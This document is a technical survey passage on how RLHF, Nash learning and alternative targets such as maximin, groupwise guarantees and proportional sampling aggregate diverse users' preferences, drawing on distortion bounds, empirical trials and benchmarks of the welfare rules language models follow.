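Asking each person for more comparisons could help, because answers from the same person would show which response is special. But the bound still applies to any method that gives little weight to a response that loses to every other response by majority, as both RLHF and the alternative described below do. Such a method must neglect a response that a few people love if a slim majority is against it, although most people would consider this property a virtue in a voting rule.

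Noise in people's choices makes these guarantees possible. When people always pick the response they prefer, their choices give no information about how strongly they prefer it, and in the classic theory of voting Borda's rule has infinite distortion. The bound above also rises without limit as β grows.

### Playing policies against each other

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed it in 2024, partly to serve groups with mixed preferences better. It uses a model that predicts how often people would prefer one response to another, rather than giving each response a single score. The predicted frequency becomes the payoff in a game between two players. Each player chooses a policy, both policies answer the same prompt, and the player whose policy gives the preferred response wins. The method looks for an equilibrium of this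 game, usually by training a model against earlier versions of itself. Like RLHF, it normally includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

For a single prompt with no penalty, the equilibrium matches a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which Germain Kreweras introduced and Peter Fishburn developed in 1984. If one response beats every other by majority, the rule always picks it. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the rule randomizes among responses. In the grief example, it gives each of the three kinds of reply a third of the time. Exact copies of the faith-affirming reply would split its third and leave the other two shares unchanged, although near-copies can still change the result.

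The proof of the guarantee is short. In equilibrium, the Nash policy wins at least half the time against any permitted opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. For any person and any two responses x and y, it is also true that

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) u(x) − (σ(β) − 1/2) u(y).

Here β/4 is the slope of the choice curve at its steepest point, and σ(β) − 1/2 is its average slope over the whole range. Now draw x from the Nash policy and y from the best policy, and average over everyone. The left side can't be negative, because the Nash policy wins at least half the time. With β = 5, this gives

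0 ≤ 1.25 × W(Nash) − 0.493 × W(best),

so the best average is at most 2.53 times the Nash policy's.

The Borda winner has a weaker guarantee because it only has to do well against a random rival, not the best policy. Gölz and colleagues apply the same inequality twice and get the square of the bound, which is 6.42 at β = 5. They also construct populations in which Borda's rule does worse than Nash learning ever can. The table gives the worst case for several values of β with no penalty for leaving the reference model. RLHF's exact worst case is unknown, but it lies within the range in the last column.

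| β | Chance of picking a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Nash learning, and the best any method can guarantee | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

Nash learning has a better worst case, but it doesn't do better for every population. In the 90/10 example with β = 5, typical replies from policy A beat those from B 57% of the time and those from C 71%, so both methods pick A, which has the highest average. With the three types of reader who want long, medium or short summaries, Nash learning picks the medium summary, as Borda's rule does, because that summary narrowly beats each of the others. Yet the medium summary has the lowest average. Playing policies against each other doesn't recover information about strength of preference that is missing from the comparisons.

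### Staying close to the reference model

The methods can differ much more when the penalty keeps the model close to its reference model. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning's guarantee stays the same. Their example of this growth uses only three kinds of response.

Suppose a chatbot can give a detailed reply, a short one or a rhyming one. For 97% of users, the detailed reply is worth 1, the short one 0.2 and the rhyming one 0. The other 3% get 1 from the rhyming reply and 0 from the others. The average utility is 0.97 for the detailed reply, 0.194 for the short one and 0.03 for the rhyming one. The developer has reused comparisons from a stronger model, so 99% of the responses annotators see are detailed. Her reference model writes short and rhyming replies equally often and almost never writes a detailed one.

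With β = 5, short and rhyming replies almost always lose to detailed ones, but rhyming replies win slightly more often (3.6% of the time, against 3.2% for short ones). The majority prefers short replies to rhyming ones, but it likes both so much less than detailed replies that this preference hardly affects how often each beats a detailed one. The minority picks rhyming over detailed 99% of the time and is indifferent between short and detailed. In direct comparisons, the short reply beats the rhyming one 71% of the time, but annotators rarely see that pair. The reward model therefore gives the rhyming reply a higher score.

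This mistake would do no harm if the model could learn to give detailed replies, which have by far the highest reward. But the reference model almost never writes them, and the penalty for departing from it is so large that training can only shift probability between short and rhyming replies. It shifts probability towards rhyming ones. The average falls towards 0.03 when 0.194 was achievable, a ratio of more than 6. At β = 10, the ratio is about 200 if the minority is only 0.1% of users and 99.99% of the responses annotators see are detailed. Nash learning avoids the problem because its opponents also have to stay close to the reference model, so short replies are mostly compared with rhyming ones, which they beat.

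The example depends on a reference model that is extraordinarily unlikely to write a detailed reply. Even if annotators saw almost nothing but detailed replies, the rhyming reply's reward would be only about 0.12 higher than the short one's, while the detailed reply's would be about 3.3 higher than either. In the ideal formula for the trained policy, a penalty weak enough to turn an even split between short and rhyming replies into 95% rhyming replies would also multiply the ratio of detailed to rhyming replies by about 10³⁶. If the reference model wrote a detailed reply even once in 10³⁰ conversations, the trained model would write almost nothing else, and nearly everyone would be happy. Real training, however, reinforces only responses that the model produces during training, and it would never produce one that rare.

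Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the compared responses come from the reference model itself. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) showed that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the compared responses and the reference model's output, not from RLHF as such. The paper analyses RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off rewards that are too high or too low. Let B be a limit on the natural logarithm of how many times more or less common a response is in the comparisons than in the reference model's output. In what the paper calls a representative regime, the distortion is proportional to βB, ignoring logarithmic factors. B is at least 2.3 if some responses are ten times as common in one source as in the other, and at least 6.9 if they are a thousand times as common, so the possible loss roughly triples. In the ideal version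 of the three-reply example, B would be nearly 90.

Oko and colleagues find that without any mismatch between the two sources, distortion grows only in proportion to β. No method can do better than about β/2 when β is large, so RLHF is then optimal up to a constant factor, though that constant may still matter to users. Gölz and colleagues' lower bound for RLHF applies even when the sources match, so for large β its worst case is at least about twice as bad as that of Nash learning. In practice, it is better to compare responses from the model being trained than to reuse comparisons of another model's responses. In their summary for general readers, Oko and colleagues write optimistically that RLHF "does not usually break down simply because users have diverse preferences".

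RLHF's distortion also depends on how the developer pairs responses. Gölz and colleagues show that it can be unlimited at any β if the two responses in a comparison aren't drawn independently. They raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models. It ranks models by fitting the same Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes, and it shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. In principle, the top-ranked model could be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

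### Guarantees for several groups at once

A guarantee about the whole population's average doesn't protect any particular group. In the 90/10 example, policy A has the highest average, so its ratio is 1. But the minority gets 0.1 from A and could get 0.65 from C, so for the minority alone the ratio is 6.5.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a method that meets the best possible bound for every group on a list at the same time. The method is for chatbots that have information about each user, such as their settings or past conversations, and can use it to tailor their answers. A developer could run Nash learning separately on each group if the groups didn't overlap, but a user may be young, a parent and an expert, and can get only one policy. Training a separate policy for every combination of K groups would require up to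 2ᴷ policies, and most combinations would have little data.

Their method instead keeps one policy for each group and answers each user with a weighted mixture of the policies for all her groups. After she compares two responses, it shifts those policies towards the response she preferred and gives more weight to the policies that did better than the mixture. With enough data, no single fixed policy can beat the result by more than a small margin on average in any group. The same argument about slopes then limits each group's distortion to 2.53 at β = 5. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. As in Gölz and colleagues' setting, each user makes a single comparison.

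If the developer could identify the minority in the 90/10 example, this bound would guarantee its members an average of at least 0.26. They would probably do much better, because Brodkey and colleagues also prove that a group's distortion approaches 1 when its members share a favourite response that the model can give. Both results apply only to groups that the developer has listed in advance and can recognise. A group she leaves out has no guarantee, and neither does a minority within a listed group.

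Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, which they treated as utilities. They simulated one comparison per person and measured how six overlapping groups fared. On average, the worst-off group's distortion was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Choosing a coffee at random gave 1.12, better than Nash learning, which trained on the whole population and raised the overall average but left several groups worse off. In a second test, a language model playing different characters rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The worst-off group's distortion was 1.07 with their method, 1.36 with Nash learning and 1.74 with random answers. Both tests involved choosing from a short list, which is much easier than training a language model.

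### From worst cases to real models

A large worst-case bound is weak evidence that a deployed model serves its users badly, because the bound covers every population that fits the assumptions, including ones that never occur in practice. In the main coffee test, for example, people always chose the coffee they rated higher. This makes β infinite, so the theory gives no guarantee, but Nash learning's worst-group ratio was only 1.28.

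A small bound isn't very reassuring either. Policy C has the lowest average in the 90/10 example, but A's average is only 1.26 times C's, so a guarantee of 2.53 wouldn't rule out any of the three policies. The ratio also depends on where the zero of the utility scale lies, which we can't learn from comparisons. If we add 1 to everyone's utility for every policy, the ratio of A to C falls to 1.10, even though the differences between policies stay the same for each person.

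The comparison also covers only policies that stay equally close to the reference model. In the three-reply example, a model that always gave the short reply would have a ratio of about 1 and an average utility of 0.194, even though detailed replies would have given users 0.97. A single ratio for the population also doesn't show who bears the loss. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore study how the shortfall arises for each participant or group, instead of measuring only its total.

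A developer would need to know β to apply the formulas to a particular chatbot. Gölz and colleagues illustrate their bound by supposing that, 1% of the time, someone would pick the worst possible response over the best. That gives β = 4.6 and a best guarantee of 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable. An error rate of 10% would give a β of 2.2 and a guarantee of 1.37, while 0.1% would give 6.9 and 3.46. Gölz and colleagues assumed the 1% rate rather than measuring it, and Brodkey and colleagues likewise chose the values of β in their simulations, from 0.5 to 4 as well as infinity.

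Measuring β would be difficult even with plenty of data. Choices depend only on β multiplied by a difference in utility, so a developer would need a pair of responses already known to be worth 0 and 1 to the person choosing. The developer would also have to separate weak preferences from careless clicks. An annotator who clicks at random one time in twenty will sometimes pick a response she strongly dislikes, and a model that doesn't account for random clicks would underestimate β. The bound would then look better than it should, because her genuine choices would carry less information about how strongly she feels than the model assumes.

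## What have trials of other targets found?

Worst-case bounds can't show how much the choice of target matters for a particular group of people. Since 2022, several research teams have trained models on targets other than average utility, or used people's recorded choices to work out who would gain and who would lose under each target.

### Statements that a group can accept

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an early DeepMind trial that tested whether a language model could write statements that people with opposing views would endorse. The researchers recruited 3,211 people in Britain and sorted them into 746 small groups. Each person wrote a short opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower speed limits. A version of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, generated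 16 candidate statements from each group's opinions. A reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each candidate, and a welfare function combined the predictions to pick one. The members then rated their agreement with the chosen statement on a seven-point scale.

In a study by Bakker and colleagues, participants preferred the statements picked for the highest average agreement to those from models that had only been prompted more than 70% of the time, and to the best human-written opinions more than 65% of the time. But when the researchers compared welfare functions, they found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest agreement within groups, so using maximin didn't reliably help the least satisfied member.

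This doesn't mean that the welfare functions agree in general. All 16 drafts aimed at consensus, so the options may rarely have included one like policy A in the 90/10 example, which suits most people very well and a few very badly. The researchers also trained the reward model only on which of two statements a person rated higher. That doesn't fix the zero of anyone's scale, so maximin may have favored a member who wasn't the least satisfied.

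The model's statements depended on whose opinions it was given. When the researchers left out a member's opinion without saying so, that member was more likely to dissent from the statement.

### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied maximin to preference training. The method groups annotators by how they choose and fits a separate reward model to each group. At each training step, it then updates the language model to favour the group with the lowest current score.

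They first tried maximin on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which they trained to write film reviews. In the training data, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Standard RLHF produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while maximin produced reviews that were both positive and short. However, the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about tone, so a short, positive review suited everybody, and a developer who maximised average utility would choose it too.

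The larger test used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B and three datasets with two groups each. GPT-4 took the place of human annotators, following a description of each group's preferences. It later compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 50 prompts to measure how often the trained model's were better. The table averages the results over the three datasets.

| Training | Win rate for the first group | Win rate for the second group |
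|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Standard RLHF, groups of equal size | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Standard RLHF, first group ten times larger | 55.0% | 45.4% |

Chakraborty and colleagues report that maximin raises the minority's win rate by more than 33% without hurting the majority. That figure matches the relative gain on the dataset with the largest improvement, where the win rate rose 15 percentage points, from 45% to 60%. The average gain over RLHF with the most lopsided data was about 12 points. But the paper describes sorting users who were evenly split between the groups, and it gives one maximin result per dataset. The fairest comparison is therefore probably with standard RLHF on evenly split data, where the same group gained only about 4 points.

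Maximin also had a higher average win rate than standard RLHF in every comparison. If standard RLHF had maximised that average, no other policy could have beaten it. So the trial is better evidence that pooled training fails to maximise the average than that maximin is the better target. To compare maximin with average utility, the researchers would have needed to train a model on the average of the two groups' scores, but their baselines all used a single pooled reward model.

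Later work also casts doubt on how well the method would work with real annotators. To sort people into groups, a developer must record who made each choice and decide how many groups there are. The method sorted the simulated users correctly after four rounds, but Halpern and colleagues doubt that real people fit into fixed groups. Shirali and colleagues' objection to maximin also applies, because each group's scores have an arbitrary zero point.

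### Whom each policy helps and harms

The most detailed comparison comes from Wojtowicz and colleagues, who used real people's choices. They describe each option by its features, and each person by how much they value each feature. They summarise a model by its impact vector, which measures how much more of each feature the model's choices contain, on average, than if it had picked between the two options at random.

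Suppose a model's choices contain 0.3 units more warmth than coin tosses would, and 0.1 units less detail. Someone who values a unit of warmth at 2 and a unit of detail at 1 gains 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. Someone who values warmth at −1 and detail at 1 gets −0.3 − 0.1 = −0.4, so coin tosses would have been better for them. The differences in warmth and detail are all we need to know about the model to calculate either gain. Because everyone's gain is a weighted sum of the same few quantities, finding the policy with the highest average gain is a standard optimisation problem, as is finding the best one that gives everyone a minimum gain.

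Comparisons can't reveal where zero utility lies, so the coin toss also serves as the zero point by convention. The common unit still depends on the assumption that people who choose equally consistently care equally strongly.

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied this to four datasets:

- Kidney allocation: people chose which of two patients should get a kidney, based on five features such as years spent waiting.
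- 412 Food Rescue: 19 people with a stake in a charity chose which of two recipients should get donated food.
- Moral Machine: people chose which of two groups of characters to save in trolley problems.
- Community Alignment: 2,387 annotators compared chatbot replies in the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built.

They fitted each person's utilities separately and compared four policies: maximising average utility, ordinary RLHF, letting a randomly drawn person decide each case (a random dictatorship), and maximising the average subject to a floor on everyone's gain. On the Community Alignment data, each of the first three, including the one with the highest average, left some annotators worse off than coin tosses would have.

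"Worse off" here means that the model's choices went against the person's preferences. In the kidney data, that person is a survey respondent who would have allocated kidneys differently. The data don't include the patients' own utilities, so a policy could satisfy every respondent and still be bad for people who need a kidney. The chatbot data come closer to measuring what users want for themselves, though annotators' choices don't always reflect that either.

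A random dictatorship gives nobody a reason to misreport their preferences, but in the worst case it can lose almost all of the achievable benefit because it ignores how much people care. As a share of the best achievable average gain over coin tosses, the losses in the four datasets were smaller, at 15.7% for kidneys, 26.0% for Community Alignment, 31.0% for food donation and 41.8% for the Moral Machine.

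The order reflects how evenly people split. If 80% of people prefer one option, 20% prefer the other, and all care equally, a random dictator picks the majority's option 80% of the time. A coin toss would pick it 50% of the time, so the random dictator achieves 60% of the possible gain over a coin toss and loses the other 40%. If 95% agree, the loss is 10%. Majorities were largest in the kidney data and smallest in the Moral Machine data.

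### A floor as extra weight

In the Community Alignment data, adding a floor removed every loss below it, but the average fell further as the floor rose. A floor of zero guarantees that nobody does worse than with coin tosses. This is always possible, because tossing coins achieves it.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the best policy under a floor also maximises a weighted sum of utilities, in which the people held exactly at the floor get extra weight and everyone else keeps their original weight. In the 90/10 example, a floor of 0.5 on everyone's expected utility leads to the mixture of A and B described earlier. The same mixture results from counting each minority user 1.8 times, which makes A and B equally good, and then using the floor to choose the mixture.

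The weight shows how much protecting the minority lowers the average. Raising the minority's floor from 0.1 to 0.6 lowers the average by 0.04, from 0.82 to 0.78. Only policy C meets a floor of 0.65, so raising the floor from 0.6 to 0.65 lowers the average by another 0.13 and increases each minority user's weight from 1.8 to 27. A developer can then decide whether a minority user's interests should count 27 times as much as anyone else's.

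If she raises the floor to the highest level that everyone can reach, she gets an improved version of maximin. Among the policies that are best for the worst-off person, she picks the one with the highest average, so she never gives up a benefit to others that wouldn't make the worst-off person worse off.

In the Community Alignment data, a small number of annotators accounted for most of the average utility lost to the floors. When the researchers removed one of these annotators, everyone else gained, because the policy could move back towards the unrestricted optimum. A few people with unusual preferences can therefore shape a model that thousands of others use, as they can under maximin, so it matters a great deal whether the researchers measured those preferences correctly.

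### Weights from the annotator pool

Ordinary RLHF also gives people weights, though nobody has to choose them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that each person fares as well, on average, under the trained model as they would if the developer answered each query by drawing an annotator at random and letting them choose the answer. Each annotator's chance of being drawn is their share of the labels for that query.

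When every comparison counts equally, an annotator who labels 500 comparisons has 25 times as much influence as one who labels 20 of the same kind. If doctors label most of the medical prompts, they mostly decide how the model answers them. A developer who recruits 90 majority and 10 minority annotators, but gets half as many labels from each minority annotator, cuts the minority's weight from 10% to about 5%.

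The result assumes that the training queries resemble the ones the model will face, and that the model chooses each reply as often as its reward scores predict annotators would. The second assumption holds in the ideal formula for the trained policy when λ is 1 and the reference model is equally likely to give either reply. With a weaker penalty (a smaller λ), the model favors the majority's reply more strongly than the annotators do. If 80% of annotators prefer a reply and λ is 0.25, the trained model gives that reply 99.6% of the time. The annotator pool still sets the weights, but the model gives the minority's preferred reply much less often than it would if it followed a randomly drawn annotator each time.

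A developer can also deliberately change the weights on annotators' labels. In the earlier population, pooled choices split 50/50, although one annotator in ten prefers the first reply by 4 and the other nine prefer the second by only 0.215. If the annotators with the strong preference supplied about 20% of the labels for this pair instead of 10%, the difference between the fitted scores would match the true average difference in utility. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that suitable weights always exist, though the weights can differ from query to query. To find them, the developer must know who gave each label and already have a good estimate of everyone's utilities.

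### How reliable are the fitted utilities?

To check the fitted utilities, Wojtowicz and colleagues predicted choices that they had held back from the fitting.

| Dataset | Comparisons per person | Correct predictions | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 87.8% | 0.285 |
| 412 Food Rescue | 45 | 79.5% | 0.447 |
| Community Alignment | 57 | 74.5% | 0.512 |
| Moral Machine | 69 | 60.1% | 1.005 |

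Log loss measures how well predicted probabilities match people's choices, and lower is better. Predicting 50% every time would score 0.693. The Moral Machine utilities score worse, even though they predict the right option more often than not, because their predicted probabilities are far too extreme. Average utility depends on how strong people's preferences are, and these utilities get that wrong, so there is little reason to trust the 41.8% loss for that dataset.

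The kidney results are much firmer. Respondents contradicted themselves on 6.9% of repeated questions, so no model of an individual could predict more than 93.1% of those choices. The fitted utilities predicted 89.9%. A model that let the value of each feature level off or accelerate did slightly better, but developers who used the simpler model would have lost only about 1% of the achievable gain.

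The chatbot data fall in between. The researchers compressed each reply into 15 features and estimated every annotator's 15 values from an average of 57 choices. Errors in those estimates can make people look more different than they are, so some annotators who appear to lose under the average may not. When the researchers randomly split each annotator's choices into two halves, the two sets of estimates of how much each person's participation helped or hurt each other person correlated at only 0.39. Maximising the average probably does leave some people worse off than chance, but identifying them would take much more data from each person.

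All four trials also involve choosing between two given options. A chatbot can write a third reply that satisfies both sides, which could make the conflict smaller than these data suggest.

### Matching the shares of opinion

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose that a model give each response about as often as people favour it, rather than maximise a welfare function. If 60% of users most like a secular reply to a message about grief and 40% most like a faith-affirming one, the model should give the secular reply about 60% of the time and the faith-affirming one about 40%. This target doesn't depend on how strongly people feel or which reply they would rank second.

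A random dictatorship would match these shares exactly, but a developer can't compute it from anonymous comparisons. Kim and colleagues therefore give each reply a probability proportional to an upper limit on its share. If a reply wins only 30% of its comparisons with some rival, at most 30% of people can like it best, so the limit they use is the reply's lowest win rate against any rival.

The result can be far from the true shares. In the earlier example, half of users like a secular reply best, half like a faith-affirming one best, and everyone ranks a balanced one second. Each reply has a limit of 50% and gets a third of the probability, although the balanced reply is nobody's favourite. That may turn out well if people find the balanced reply nearly as good as their favourite, but the method cannot measure whether they do.

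Kim and colleagues first tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured proportionality by the lowest ratio between a film's probability of being recommended and the share of people who liked it best, so 1 is perfect and 0 means that the model never recommends some group's favourite. Their method scored 0.49, while RLHF and Nash learning both scored 0, but its win rate against a randomly chosen film was lower, at 60% compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for Nash learning. A setting in the method lets the developer gradually trade proportionality for a higher win rate.

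The results for language models are less clear. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on simulated people's favourite colours. Proportionality rose from 0 under DPO to only 0.09, while the win rate against the original model fell from 86% to 62%. In another test, GPT-4.1 labelled answers to ordinary instructions for simulated groups with different preferences. Proportionality barely differed between the two methods when the groups wanted different levels of expertise (0.14 and 0.13), but differed more when they wanted different styles (0.50 and 0.38). GPT-4.1 also classified which group each answer suited, and the researchers think its errors obscured the effect.

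Proportionality makes most sense for matters of taste. If 30% of annotators believe a false claim about a medicine, a proportional model would repeat the claim to 30% of the users who ask about it.

### Which rule do language models follow?

A model that allocates resources or negotiates for people has to weigh their interests itself, so researchers have also tested what rule a model follows by default. *GT-HarmBench* contains 1,535 scenarios, such as two countries deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons, based on six two-player games. Two copies of the same model play each game without communicating. Across 15 models, their choices led to the highest total utility 61% of the time.

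Scoring the models by maximin or Nash welfare instead of total welfare would change little, because all three rank the same outcomes best in 90% of the scenarios. The exceptions are all versions of Chicken, in which each side can back down or press on. For example, both players might get 3 if both back down, but if only one does, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. The total is 6 either way, but maximin and Nash welfare rank the equal outcome higher.

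This agreement comes from the design of the games. Both players face the same choices and payoffs, so neither is permanently in the minority, and the outcome with the highest total is usually also fair. The benchmark can test whether models cooperate, but not how they would treat the ten users in the 90/10 example. Their cooperation also depends heavily on how the game is presented. When the researchers removed the story from the Prisoner's Dilemma and left only the numbers, models made the self-interested choice 91% of the time.

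Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, built a test in which fairness and efficiency conflict. Each of 20 language models acted as an allocator, handing out questions to 12 smaller models. The researchers treated each question as a job opportunity that benefits whichever model gets it. They measured efficiency by correct answers relative to cost, and fairness, on a scale from 0 to 1, by how evenly the allocator spread the work. They concluded that most models have a strong utilitarian tendency.

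The paper's own baselines make this doubtful. A simple rule that gave work to the recipients with the best record so far scored 122 for efficiency and 0.25 for fairness. The most efficient language model scored only 69 for efficiency, and GPT-5 scored 44, with a fairness of 0.42. A rule that gave each question to whoever had received the fewest was nearly as efficient as GPT-5, at 39, and much fairer, at 0.96. A committed utilitarian should have done much better than these models, but the models may just have been bad at finding the strongest recipients, since they saw only the three most recent rounds.

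Shi and colleagues measured how models trade total output against an equal distribution of work, and they found that threats or temptations in the prompt could make the models fairer. "Efficiency" in this test isn't the recipients' average utility. If each question benefits its recipient equally, moving a question from one recipient to another leaves the average unchanged, so an allocator who cared only about that average would have no reason to favour the strongest.

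*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how people and models divided goods among several individuals in ten small problems. People often made everyone equally well off, but the models rarely did. The models also didn't give priority to the worst-off person. They gave more weight to avoiding envy, meaning that nobody should prefer someone else's share to their own. In some problems, both people and models threw away an item to avoid envy, although giving it to anyone would have raised average utility. Most of these models were older than the ones Shi and colleagues tested, so the difference between the two studies' results may reflect the models as well as the task.
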